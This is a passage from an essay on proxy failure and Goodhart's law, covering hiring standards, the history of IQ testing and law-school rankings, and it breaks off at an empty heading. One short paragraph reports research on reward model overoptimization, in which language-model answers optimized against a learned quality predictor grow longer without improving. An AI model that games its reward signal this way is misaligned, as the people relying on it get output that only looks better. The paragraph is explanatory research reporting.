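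If the variances are reversed, with ability at 2 and display skill at 1, display's share falls from 0.50 to 0.33, 0.20 and 0.11, and the standard improves by itself. The direction depends on which trait varies more among the applicants, regardless of how much the firm needs each one. A firm that interviews only people with superb grades may narrow the range of ability it sees, so that the outcome depends on display skill. Coaching that brought every applicant to the same level of polish would push the standard towards ability. Being less selective would not help, because taking the top half instead of the top 2% shrinks the recruits' lead in both traits by the same proportion.

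An outside criterion helps. Suppose the firm checks whether its consultants' forecasts for clients came true, and this evidence, which reflects only ability, supplies a share *m* of each new standard. The recruits' profile supplies the rest. If display's current share is *d*, its share in the next round is (1 − *m*) × 2*d*/(1 + *d*), and it stops changing when it reaches 1 − 2*m*. With *m* at 0.1, display still ends up with 0.8 of the weight, and the score's correlation with ability is only 0.17. With *m* at 0.25, display's share settles at 0.5. With *m* at 0.5 or more, it falls towards zero. The more widely display skill varies, the more outside evidence the firm needs. If the variance of display skill were 4, outside evidence would have to supply three quarters of the standard to eliminate display's weight.

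The model assumes that ability and display skill are unrelated, which is often false. If the two had a correlation of 0.5, display's share would level off at about 0.66, and the score's correlation with ability would fall only from 0.81 to 0.71. The loop does much less harm when people who are good at the display also tend to be good at the work.

It also assumes that the same sort of people apply each time, although real applicants learn what the judges like. If judges copy only part of the recruits' profile, the standard drifts more slowly but ends in the same place. A written rule that nobody revises would stop the drift, and so would judges who could tell polish from ability and ignored the polish. Rivera's interviews don't show how widely each trait varied among applicants. The table shows that a standard can drift this way under the stated assumptions, but real firms may be far from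 meeting them.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The candidate who scores 3 but has an expected ability of 1.5 is an example of regressional failure. Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects on its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players on height alone and treats it as the easiest failure to overcome, since a judge who knows how noisy a score is can discount the score accordingly. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both views are partly right, because if the firm halves every score to estimate ability, it no longer expects too much of its recruits, but the ranking stays the same and it hires the same ten people.

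Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first noticed the link. Suppose a firm finds that candidates who answer faster usually reason better, and starts hiring the very fastest. Some of them may be fast because they answer before thinking. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The firm may have used too simple a rule, such as a straight line fitted to part of a curve, or the relationship may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A discount based on ordinary candidates doesn't protect the firm in either case, and *Embedded Agency* points out that such a sharp change is hard to anticipate.

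In causal failure, someone intervenes in a way that disturbs what made the proxy and the goal correlate. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose scores are correlated partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains the class in test-taking, scores rise and the two tests become less correlated. Each test could still become a better measure of what the students know if the training brings everyone to the same level of test-taking skill. If the teacher changes the marks instead, the scores also rise but become useless as a measure.

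AI models can show a similar failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies what happens when developers optimize a model's answers against a prediction of how good they are, and uses answer length as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because having more information makes a writer's answers both longer and better. Selecting for length then gives longer answers that are no better.

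Adversarial failure needs another party with its own goals. The contractors who taught the answers in Texarkana are an example. Manheim and Garrabrant call this sort of case a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The other party can also exploit a standard without being offered a reward. For example, a partner who wants the firm to hire his friends might coach them for the interview. His friends would then be overrepresented among the recruits, even though they are no more able than the other applicants.

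*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on the evaluation and safety of language models, warns that applying any of these labels requires evidence of the mechanism, not just symptoms. All four could explain why top scorers disappoint the firm that hired them. The formula for expected ability can narrow the possibilities, because it predicts how large an ordinary shortfall should be. If recruits fall much further short than that, the firm should look for another cause. It could check whether the gap appears only among extreme scorers, whether it opened after a new coaching course began, or whether it is largest among candidates whose coaches were paid by results.

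### Pressure on a proxy and what holds it back

John and colleagues argue that a single process underlies these different failures. They identify two conditions that together put pressure on a proxy to drift from its goal. Rewards or selection must depend on the proxy, and it must be possible to raise the proxy in ways that don't serve the goal equally well. Job interviews meet both conditions, but a 100-metre race held to find the fastest runner over that distance meets only the first.

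John and colleagues expect the pressure to increase with the stakes and with the complexity of the system, because a complicated system is more likely to contain some easy way of raising the proxy without improving what it stands for. The claim about complexity is plausible, but they acknowledge that it still needs rigorous testing.

Pressure does not always lead to failure. Some displays depend so directly on the underlying quality that nobody can fake them. Judges may also face selection. If a sales department inflates its figures, the company eventually loses money, so its managers have a reason to stop the practice. If they don't, the company may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, since a constraint at the top limits failure at every level below. In the model of the drifting standard, the share *m* represents this constraint. A consulting firm whose clients can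 tell good advice from bad will have a larger *m* than one whose clients also judge by polish.

The constraint is weakest where nobody higher up has an independent view of the goal. In a commentary published with the article by John and colleagues, the independent researcher Milind Watve argues that science is in this position because the bodies that fund and evaluate research cannot see scientific progress directly and may confuse it with publications and citations. Watve calls a measure that consumes its own goal a "predatory proxy", which is close to substitution. John and colleagues reply that the many complaints about the problem show that the measure has not fully replaced the goal.

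Judges can also respond to failure by changing the proxy, which may start an arms race. Candidates find an easier way to produce the display, judges demand more of it or add a new requirement, and candidates adapt again. John and colleagues call this the proxy treadmill, and give the example of universities that add extracurricular activities to their criteria as test scores inflate. The standard then keeps changing, whereas in the model it settles.

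A standard can survive even after everyone has noticed that it is uninformative. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained how this could happen with peacocks' tails. Once most peahens prefer large tails, a peahen who chooses a small-tailed mate will have sons that other peahens reject, so she does better by sharing the common preference even if a large tail is no evidence of health. Fisher's process is the closest biological analogue of the drifting standard, because the trait and the preference for it are inherited together. John and colleagues compare this process with Princeton University's attempt to curb grade inflation on its own. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it abandoned the policy. Judges who would prefer a better standard may likewise be unwilling to adopt it first.

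One limit of the theory is that existing mathematical models of proxy failure belong to particular fields. John and colleagues say it is unclear how these models relate to one another or what a formal model of their unified process would look like. Another limit is that whether a proxy has failed depends on the goal. One commentator objected that a peahen's goal might be to have attractive sons, in which case a magnificent tail serves it perfectly. Similarly, a consulting firm might say that impressing clients is the job, so polish is part of the ability it wants. John and colleagues accept that there is no single correct goal. That is reasonable, but a firm should then state its goal before looking at the results, because otherwise it can describe whatever its interviews select for as what it wanted.

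In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues also distinguished open failure, in which a proxy was poor from the start, from closed failure, in which a proxy gets worse because people pursue it. Relying more heavily on a proxy may still help in the open case but will tend to make things worse in the closed one. Psychological tests can be hard to classify. Some psychologists complain that their colleagues routinely use tests without enough evidence of construct validity. John and colleagues first treat this as open failure, since the researchers' efforts to understand a trait did not make the tests poor. They then point out that competition to publish may favor tests that give simple scores over tests that measure the trait well, which would make the failure closed.

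### When maximizing a proxy does harm

Unlike selection, training changes people, sometimes weakening abilities that nobody measures. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines when pursuing a proxy makes things worse. Neth uses a model by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the value of an outcome depends on many features, the proxy counts only some of them, and resources are limited.

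Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing a proxy that counts only some features drives every uncounted feature to its minimum. If an uncounted feature is still above its minimum, moving resources from it to a counted feature raises the proxy further.

One of Neth's examples has two features, which could stand for a student's skill at exam questions, *x*, and at unfamiliar problems, *y*. The true value is *x* + *y*. Neither skill can fall below zero, and limited time restricts the student to combinations in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is no more than 20. The highest possible total is about 6.64, with about 3.32 of each skill. A tutor who cares only about the exam will raise *x* to about 4.25 and let *y* fall to zero, so the total is also about 4.25. That leaves a student who started with 3 of each (a total of 6) worse off, and one who started with 2 of each (a total of 4) slightly better off.

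Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness to explain when such harm occurs. Roughly, it requires that no feature can keep falling forever without resources running out or the total value falling. Neth argues that this condition does not correctly identify when harm occurs. It holds in the tutor's case, yet the student who started with 2 of each gains, because skill at unfamiliar problems cannot fall below zero. It also excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, even though proxies can fail on such scales too.

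Neth suggests two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best achievable outcome includes more than the minimum of some uncounted feature. Maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to the best outcome. Actual Balance is stronger. It holds if losing all of some uncounted feature would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever they gained elsewhere. In that case, maximizing the proxy is eventually worse than doing nothing. The student who started with 3 of each meets this condition, but the one who started with 2 does not.

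A proxy can also leave something out without doing any harm. If an hour of study improves either skill equally, and skill at exam questions is worth twice as much as skill at unfamiliar problems, the best plan is to spend every hour on the exam. Leaving a feature out of a test is a problem only if the feature is worth the effort needed to develop it.

These results describe the end point of optimization but don't show how soon problems begin. A student might gain from exam practice for years before losing anything important. Neth's version also mostly leaves out uncertainty and people who game the proxy. It therefore supports caution about pushing a measure to its limit, but offers much weaker support for avoiding moderate use.

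Neth considers several remedies. One is to keep changing the proxy so that it counts the features that matter most at the time, but this requires measuring the things that people adopted the proxy to avoid measuring. Using several proxies helps if they cover different features, though they may all miss the same one. John and colleagues add that combining many measures into a single score does not remove the risk, because people can still aim at the combined score. A more modest plan is to pursue the best available proxy and stop when things get worse. This doesn't require a precise measure of ability, but it does require some way of noticing that ability is falling while scores are still rising.

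## Did intelligence tests come to define intelligence?

For most of the twentieth century, schools and employers used intelligence tests to sort people. Testers then pointed to the schooling and jobs of high scorers as evidence that the tests worked. Critics call this reasoning circular, and the history of the tests shows how far they are right. The first successful test, however, was an attempt to replace unreliable judges.

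### Binet's answer to unreliable judges

In 1904 the French government appointed a commission on schooling for children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. It decided that no child should enter a special class without an examination, but did not specify what the examination should be. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon set out to design one. At the time, doctors classified such children by general impression and often disagreed. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, Binet and Simon (1916) mention a child who came to an asylum with four certificates, each with a different diagnosis. They also suspected that a doctor who ran an institution might unconsciously rate patients too low on arrival and too high on discharge, which would make the treatment look more effective than it was.

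Teachers did no better. Binet asked three of them to judge the same five children, and their estimates hardly agreed. One had compared every child with the first she examined, and another had compared them with a child she knew and thought clever, much as Rivera's interviewers compared candidates with themselves.

Binet and Simon replaced these impressions with short tasks, such as repeating digits, counting coins and spotting absurdities in a statement, and gave them to every child in the same way. They tried the tasks on about 200 children and assigned each task to the age at which two thirds to three quarters of children passed it. A nine-year-old who did only as well as a typical seven-year-old had a "mental age" of seven.

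Binet and Simon kept a task if older children passed it more often than younger ones, and if children already known to be bright passed it more often than dull children of the same age. Age is a true outside criterion because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the child. But height also increases with age, so age alone can't show that a task measures intelligence. To compare children of the same age, Binet and Simon had to rely on sources such as teachers' assessments. These had some value because teachers' mistakes about individual children partly cancel out over a large group, though a bias that most teachers share, such as a liking for talkative children, does not.

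Children's results on the scale could still differ from their school performance. One school turned away Germaine, an eleven-year-old who was at least three years behind in her work. On the scale she was barely a year behind, and Binet and Simon judged her intelligence normal. In 1911 Binet removed tasks that depended heavily on schooling, such as taking dictation. Yet according to the philosopher Gökhan Akbay in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Binet also claimed that year that "the first in school are likely to be the first in life".

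### Terman checks new tasks against old ones

Henry Goddard, who ran a research laboratory at an institution in New Jersey, at first thought the scale too simple to work. He changed his mind when it classified the children there much as the staff already did. By 1916 his laboratory had distributed 88,000 record forms.

That year Lewis Terman of Stanford University published the Stanford-Binet, the version that became standard in the United States. It gave each child an intelligence quotient, or IQ, which was mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. A nine-year-old with a mental age of seven had an IQ of 78. Terman based the scale for children largely on 905 pupils in Californian communities of average social standing, leaving out those born abroad. He moved tasks up and down the scale until the typical child of each age scored about 100.

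To find out whether a task measured intelligence, Terman grouped children of the same age by their IQ on the whole scale and checked whether the high-IQ group passed the task more often. He argued that if they did, anyone who rejected the task would have to reject the whole scale. Wanting tasks to agree is reasonable, since a task unrelated to all the others probably measures something else. But this check cannot detect a fault that the tasks share. If most of them reward a large English vocabulary, a new task can qualify by rewarding it too. The consulting firm's standard drifted in a similar way, but through its choice of recruits rather than tasks.

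Terman also compared IQs with teachers' ratings of intelligence and found a correlation of 0.48. He investigated the serious disagreements and blamed the teachers, who he said had judged children by their classwork and forgotten that some were much older or younger than their classmates. He counted these disagreements as further support for the scale. If a tester always reasoned this way, no disagreement could count against the test. But Terman's explanation was specific enough that school records could have refuted it, and he was probably right about those children.

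Terman had a weaker case when he redefined what people then called "feeble-mindedness". It usually meant an inability to compete on equal terms with other people or to manage one's own affairs with ordinary prudence. Terman found this definition too vague and proposed that anyone who scored below 70 should count as feeble-minded. This plainly substituted a test score for evidence of how a person lived, at a time when American states were confining and sterilizing people whom officials classified as feeble-minded.

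During the First World War the US Army tested more than 1.7 million men. Psychologists converted the results into mental ages and alarmed the public by announcing that the average soldier's was 13 or 14. Terman's standard for adults rested on fewer than 400 people, including unemployed men, delinquent adolescents and high-school students, so the surprising result was also a reason to doubt the standard. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the army tests in 1922. Ernest Hilgard recounts in *Intelligence* (Linn, 1989) that Lippmann accepted that the tests might identify some kind of ability but objected to calling it intelligence. Boring tried to settle this quarrel by defining intelligence as what the tests test.

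By the mid-1930s the Stanford-Binet was widely used. Time reported that about 250,000 people in the United States had their IQs scored in the year before the test's first revision, which Terman and Maud Merrill published in 1937. According to the Science Museum Group, the revision included a second set of questions to guard against coaching.

In 1916 Terman took the symmetrical spread of scores as a discovery about intelligence. By 1937 he and Merrill acknowledged that they had to assume a bell curve to build the scale, and compared this to lifting oneself over a fence by one's bootstraps. A tester can produce many different spreads by choosing easier or harder tasks. Terman and Merrill also removed tasks that favoured one sex, after girls had scored two or three points higher than boys at most ages in the earlier research. This may have been fair, but equal averages on the revised scale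 were then no evidence that the sexes were equally intelligent. Akbay reports that they judged the revised scale's validity by its agreement with the original.

David Wechsler, chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, saw several of these problems. A child who stayed the same number of standard deviations below the average for their age would have a Stanford-Binet IQ of 76 at six and 84 at fourteen. Wechsler fixed this by basing scores directly on that distance from the average. He also pointed out that agreement with an older test is evidence only for people who already trust that test. He questioned whether progress at school could show that Binet's scale was right, since Binet had built it because teachers' judgments were unreliable. Wechsler then used both kinds of evidence to support his own scale, whose descendants are still among the most widely used intelligence tests.

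### Akbay's argument from the thermometer

Akbay calls this history "degenerate bootstrapping". He accepts that a young science has to start with a rough definition and a poor instrument and use each to improve the other. The first devices for measuring heat, for example, responded to air pressure as well as temperature. As physicists understood heat better, they could build instruments that separated the two, and these helped them improve the theory. Physicists also never defined temperature as whatever mercury does in a tube, so they could tell when a thermometer was faulty.

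With intelligence, Akbay argues, the definition, the measurements and the evidence of validity kept adjusting to one another without a check from outside:

1. Binet and Terman thought of intelligence as judgment and abstract thinking, and looked for it in tasks like those of the classroom.
2. High scorers then got good grades, partly because school examinations resemble the tests.
3. Researchers used the correlations among scores to calculate underlying factors, and named the factors by looking at the tasks.
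4. They judged new tests by how well these measured the factors.

Alan Kaufman designed a test for children around theories of how the brain processes information. Critics faulted it for not measuring the abilities in the standard classification, which researchers had derived from earlier tests. Akbay sees the same reliance on existing tests in brain imaging. Researchers look for features of the brain that correlate with IQ, so IQ remains the standard for interpreting the scans.

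This explains well why a century of testing has produced so little agreement about what intelligence is, but it is a weaker argument that the tests fail to measure anything real. People can track a quality reliably before they have a theory of it, as they did with heat. Akbay's claim that the outside criteria were never independent is convincing for school grades. He addresses job performance in a footnote that cites a correlation of about 0.2 from older books.

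### How a lottery could predict success

In 1973 the Harvard psychologist David McClelland argued in *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* that it is also circular to validate tests by job status, because tests help decide who gets which job. In the Middle Ages, people needed Latin to enter law, medicine or theology. A Latin test would therefore have predicted who became a lawyer, and the sons of families who used Latin would have done best on it, but that would not show that it measured general ability. McClelland saw a modern equivalent in Massachusetts, where applicants to the police had to know words such as "quell" and "lexicon". A man who failed might have to work as a janitor, which would strengthen the correlation between low scores and low-status jobs.

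An invented example shows how powerful this effect can be. Suppose that the "test" is a lottery.

1. **Test.** A thousand children draw lots, and officials record the 200 winners as having high ability.
2. **School place.** A selective school admits the 200 winners and nobody else.
3. **Degree.** Of the winners, 160 go on to earn degrees. Of the other 800 children, 80 do.
4. **Occupation.** The professions accept only graduates, and three quarters of graduates enter them. That makes 120 winners and 60 others.
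5. **"Validated" test.** A researcher finds that 60% of the high scorers became professionals, compared with 7.5% of the rest, and declares the test valid.

Winning the lottery correlates at 0.55 with entering a profession, although the lottery measured nothing. In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined long-term studies of real tests and found a correlation of about 0.45 between early scores and later occupational status. Where scores, or schoolwork that resembles the tests, control entry to an occupation, a correlation of that size is therefore weak evidence that the tests measure ability.

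But a lottery should differ from a real test in other ways. Winning should be unrelated to how well children did on other tasks before the draw. It should predict nothing where nobody acted on the result. And among people doing the same job, winners should be no better at it than the rest unless their school taught them more.

McClelland's own figures are mixed. He reprinted data on children from a typical American town, showing how many from each group went to college.

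| IQ in sixth grade | Higher-status families | Lower-status families |
|---|---|---|
| High | 71% | 23% |
| Low | 18% | 5% |

McClelland stressed that high scorers from lower-status families were hardly more likely to go to college than low scorers from higher-status ones. This is a serious point about opportunity, but in both kinds of family, high scorers were about four times as likely to go as low scorers, so family status cannot be the whole explanation. He also compared eight of his former students who had earned straight As with eight who had barely passed, and could not tell their careers apart 15 to 18 years later. Comparing students from the same college sensibly held one credential constant, but sixteen people are too few to show much.

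### Correlations that testers did not build in

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tasks look nothing alike. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at copying a pattern with blocks or repeating digits backwards. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described this tendency in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor in intelligence, which he called *g*.

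Terman's way of choosing tasks guaranteed some agreement within his own scale, but not between tests by people with different theories. Louis Thurstone, who developed a method for finding several distinct abilities, eventually described them as correlated. In 2004 Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported on 436 adults who had taken three large sets of tests from different developers. The general factors from the three sets correlated almost perfectly. In 2019 Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham examined 97 samples from 31 non-Western countries and found a general factor in 94 of them.

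Tests don't always agree this well. Hilgard describes a 1901 study in which Clark Wissler gave Columbia University students simple tests of things like reaction time and the senses. The scores' correlations with college grades ranged from −0.28 to 0.39, and Wissler concluded that the tests measured only special abilities. The correlations may have been weak partly because everyone tested had already got into Columbia. The episode supports both sides. It shows that such correlations are not automatic, but also that early psychologists turned away from a kind of test partly because it did not match college grades.

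The general factor might not be a single thing. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern of correlations would appear if every task drew on a different sample of many small, independent mental processes. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that it would also appear if separate abilities helped one another grow during childhood. The correlations are good evidence that scores reveal something useful well beyond the particular test, but Akbay is right that they do not explain what it is.

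Survival comes closer to being a criterion that testers do not control. In 1932 researchers tested nearly every eleven-year-old at school in Scotland. Lawrence Whalley and Ian Deary later traced children from Aberdeen, and reported in 2001 that those who had scored 15 points lower than others were 79% as likely to be alive at 76. In 2011 Catherine Calvin and colleagues combined 16 studies, covering more than a million people in total, and found that every 15 additional points was associated with a 24% lower risk of death during the study period.

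Deaths are recorded without reference to IQ, but high scorers may still live longer partly because they get more schooling and safer jobs. In Calvin's analysis, adjusting for social class in childhood made little difference to the association between scores and mortality, but adjusting for education reduced it by roughly half. Part of the link may therefore be due to the credentials that McClelland had in mind. Education may also make people better at looking after their health, in which case adjusting for it removes some of the effect of ability itself.

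### How well do scores predict performance at work?

Comparing people who do the same job removes much of the effect of credentials, since all of them have already been let into the job. McClelland knew of a 1966 review by Edwin Ghiselli that reported that test scores correlated 0.42 with success in training and 0.23 with proficiency on the job. He distrusted these figures because Ghiselli had not explained how each study measured proficiency, and McClelland guessed that many had relied on supervisors' opinions. He had reason to worry about such opinions, because in Chicago, black police officers whom superiors rated highly also tended to score high on a scale of deference, while white officers showed no such pattern.

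He also noticed that the correlation was −0.08 for door-to-door canvassers and 0.45 for people selling stocks and bonds. He suggested that bond salesmen needed the right accent, manners and connections, which came from the same family background as high scores.

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, a summary of 85 years of research that became the standard reference for employers. They put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, with a range from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. They attributed this difference to the complexity of the work, whereas McClelland had pointed to social status. Complex jobs usually have high status too, so the difference alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

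The figure of 0.51 was much higher than most correlations that researchers had observed, because it included two corrections. Supervisors' ratings are inconsistent, which weakens their correlation with test scores. Employers may also have turned away low scorers, and a narrow range of scores weakens the correlation further, as it did among the consulting firm's ten recruits. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.25. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, where 1 is perfect consistency, the first correction raises it to 0.32. If the workers' scores also vary only two thirds as much as the applicants' did, the second correction raises it to 0.46.

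Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the correction for a narrow range of scores had been far too large. Most of the studies had tested people already in their jobs, whom employers had generally hired for reasons other than test scores, so hiring had probably narrowed the range only a little. Sackett's team estimated the correlation at 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers follow a fixed scoring scheme, had the highest correlation, at 0.42.

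In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that the range can narrow substantially even in studies of current employees, and that when it does, leaving out the correction makes tests look worse than they are. Sackett's team answered that a correction needs a credible estimate of the narrowing, which is not available for most of the old studies. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues analysed 113 studies from this century, covering about 40,000 workers. The observed correlation was 0.16 and the corrected correlation was 0.22. It is unclear how much of the fall is due to changes in jobs and how much to differences between the studies.

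These differences matter in practice. If an employer hires the top tenth of applicants by test score, a correlation of 0.51 between scores and job performance implies that the average recruit would outperform about 81% of applicants. With a correlation of 0.31 the figure is about 71%, and with 0.22 it is 65%. Hiring at random would give 50%.

Ratings remain a poor criterion whichever correction is right, but the US Army collected better evidence in the 1980s. It gave about 4,000 soldiers in nine jobs both practical tasks and written tests of job knowledge. After correction for a narrow range, general mental ability correlated 0.63 with technical proficiency, 0.31 with effort and leadership, and 0.16 with personal discipline. The Army measured the last two mainly through ratings and personnel records. This pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if test scores mostly predicted who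 would please a superior. The written tests probably raised the 0.63 somewhat, since people who are good at one written test are often good at another.

So McClelland was wrong to suspect that scores predict little besides credentials, though the evidence of his day was as poor as he said. The best current estimates of how well scores predict supervisors' ratings are close to the modest correlation he thought too weak to justify the power given to the tests.

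### The Flynn effect

Testers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, which for decades hid a large rise in performance. In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, compared the results of Americans who had taken both an older and a newer test. They tended to score higher on the older one, because its norms came from an earlier, lower-scoring generation. Flynn calculated that the American average had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. In 1987 he reported gains in 14 countries, including about 20 points among Dutch conscripts between 1952 and 1982. People now call this rise the Flynn effect.

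The average Dutch conscript of 1952 would have had an IQ of about 80 by the standards of 1982. Flynn found it hard to believe that intelligence had risen so much in thirty years without anyone noticing the results in schools or science. He concluded at the time that the tests measured something only weakly connected with intelligence.

The gains were also uneven. Between the late 1940s and the early 2000s, American children gained about 24 points on the part of Wechsler's test that asks how two things are alike, but about 4 points in vocabulary and 2 in arithmetic. Flynn later argued that people had become used to classifying things in abstract terms. A child in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals.

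Psychologists use the idea of measurement invariance to test whether such a rise reflects ability. A test is invariant between two generations if people with the same ability get the same scores on average, whichever generation they belong to. In a simple model, a person's score on part *j* of the test is

*x*ⱼ = *τ*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ*η* + *ε*ⱼ

where *η* is ability, *λ*ⱼ is how strongly that part depends on ability, *τ*ⱼ is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, and *ε*ⱼ is everything else, which averages zero. If *τ*ⱼ and *λ*ⱼ stay the same and only ability rises, by an amount Δ*η*, the average score on each part should rise by *λ*ⱼΔ*η*. Vocabulary and similarities depend on general ability to about the same degree, so they should have risen together. A gain of 24 points on one and 4 on the other suggests that *τ*ⱼ changed, meaning that similarities questions became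 easier for people of the same general ability.

In 2004 Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and colleagues applied a fuller version of this test to five sets of data from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. Invariance failed in all of them, so a rise in the underlying abilities could not fully account for the gains. Some of the rise may still have been real, and classifying things abstractly is a useful skill even if it is narrower than intelligence. But an IQ of 100 in 1950 does not describe the same performance as an IQ of 100 in 2000, and no simple conversion shows how the two generations compare in ability.

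A test can rank people of the same generation well even if it compares generations badly. The Flynn effect is therefore compatible with the evidence on survival and job performance, which mostly comes from comparing people of similar age.

### How much of the charge survives?

If intelligence had come to mean a high test score, Flynn's argument would have made no sense, and psychologists would have had to accept that young Dutchmen in 1952 were much less intelligent than those in 1982. Many psychologists instead questioned the comparison, relying on an idea of intelligence that did not come from the test. Test scores never fully replaced that idea, even though researchers built the tests in a partly circular way.

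Akbay's charge holds up mainly as a criticism of which abilities the tests include. Schoolwork and earlier tests strongly influenced that choice, and no accepted theory shows what the tests leave out or how much those omissions should matter. The scores' success in predicting other things supports calling them a measure of a broad and useful mental ability, but it gives much less support to treating that ability as the whole of intelligence or to ranking people by small differences in IQ.

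Test scores most fully replaced other evidence of intelligence where officials needed a cut-off. In 2002 the US Supreme Court prohibited the execution of people with intellectual disability. Florida's courts then refused to consider other evidence of disability from any prisoner who had scored above 70, including Freddie Lee Hall, whose scores in evidence ranged from 71 to 80. The Supreme Court struck down Florida's rule in 2014 by five votes to four. It held that courts must allow for the tests' margin of error and, when a score falls within that margin, hear evidence of how the person has coped with everyday life. Terman had set that kind of evidence aside in 1916 because he thought it too vague.

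## How do schools and universities change when a score counts?

Most people take an intelligence test once or twice and never see the scoring manual, but a school that gets a published score every year can study the formula and move money, staff and student places to raise the next one. Researchers have looked at this most closely in American law schools, which a magazine ranks, and in American public schools, which states have rewarded or punished for their pupils' test results.

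### How a rank can make itself true

U.S. News & World Report has ranked law schools every year since 1990. The ranking combines surveys of each school's reputation with figures such as how many graduates find jobs and how well new students scored on the LSAT, the law-school admission test. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than a hundred law-school administrators and professors about how the ranking had affected their schools. Some of the deans had worked in legal education before the ranking existed and could compare the two periods.

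Espeland and Sauder attribute part of the effect to self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a rank and their actions make it come true. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but a chance difference in one statistic puts one of them 20th and the other 30th. Strong applicants admitted to both choose the higher-ranked school, so its median LSAT score rises. More employers recruit there, so more of its graduates find jobs. The professors and judges who fill in the reputation survey cannot know nearly 200 schools well, so some rely on what they remember of last year's list. After several rounds, the ranking is accurate because the schools really do differ, partly as a result of the earlier rankings.

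There is good evidence for the survey step. In 2010 Michael Bastedo and Nicholas Bowman found that a college's published rank influenced how leaders of other colleges later rated its reputation, even after accounting for its earlier reputation and changes in its measured quality.

Some students had also come to define a school's quality by its rank. Espeland and Sauder's *rating the rankings* (2009), a shorter account of the research, quotes a law student who expected a school's prestige to help at every stage of a career. When the interviewer asked what "prestigious" meant, the student answered, "U.S. News & World Report. It's the only way to go."

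It is harder to show that applicants respond to each year's changes in rank. Frye and Ryan (2025), in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, ranked law schools by the grades and LSAT scores of their new students. They checked whether schools that rose in U.S. News attracted a stronger class the following year. For changes in rank between 2014 and 2021, the yearly correlations ran from −0.12 to 0.09, all close to zero. Frye and Ryan conclude that applicants largely ignore the rankings. That seems too strong, because most yearly changes were small, and the result is weak evidence about the advantage of being 10th for decades rather than 60th. Their earlier work also found that students' choices broadly matched the U.S. News order. Still, applicants probably hardly notice a fall of two places, even if it makes a law school panic.

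Old prestige could also explain why the top of the list changed so little. The New Republic's *Yale Law School's Revolt of the Elites* says the ranking was reverse-engineered to reproduce a hierarchy the elite schools had already created. A commentator in Bloomberg Law's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings* thinks that before U.S. News most people would have named Harvard the best law school, and that Yale owes its number-one image largely to the magazine. Both may be right, since a ranking could preserve the general order and still change which school people saw as the best.

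### One scale for unlike schools

The other mechanism in the 2007 study is commensuration, which means converting different qualities into numbers on a single scale. One law school may train local prosecutors in evening classes and another future professors. Once each has an overall score, anyone can say which is better and by how much, but the scores don't show that the schools have different purposes.

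The order of schools in a ranking depends on how the criteria are weighted. When Espeland and Sauder wrote, reputation counted about twice as much as selectivity, and they saw no good reason for this. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor at Indiana University, illustrated the point with an online game that ranks law schools by any mix of criteria the user chooses, including whether there is a Tibetan restaurant within 600 meters.

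Schools moved money towards what the formula counted. Many spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures for people who might fill in the reputation survey, though administrators admitted they seldom read the ones they received, and one dean put them straight into the recycling bin. Many schools also gave more scholarships to applicants with high LSAT scores and fewer to applicants in need. Careers staff spent time tracking down every graduate's job status, which left less time to advise students. Some felt torn between telling a student to wait for a better job and telling them to take the first offer, which would count as employment when the statistics were due.

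Some tactics had almost no educational purpose. Some schools moved new students with lower scores into part-time programs to improve their selectivity figures, and others encouraged professors to take leave in spring because the ranking counted them in the autumn. One college offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation, which raised the share of alumni who gave. Interviews and anecdotes like these are good evidence that the practices existed, but they don't show how common each one was or whether students learned less as a result.

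The interviews also contain a version of the consulting firm's loop. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Sauder recalls associate deans whose colleagues had lost their jobs over poor numbers, and says people good at managing the numbers were taking over such posts. Espeland adds that universities ask candidates for dean what they would do about the school's ranking or reputation. A dean hired for a plan to raise the rank has a reason to keep treating the rank as the goal. Sauder suspects that newer deans question it less, but says this needs research.

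### The boycott and the new formula

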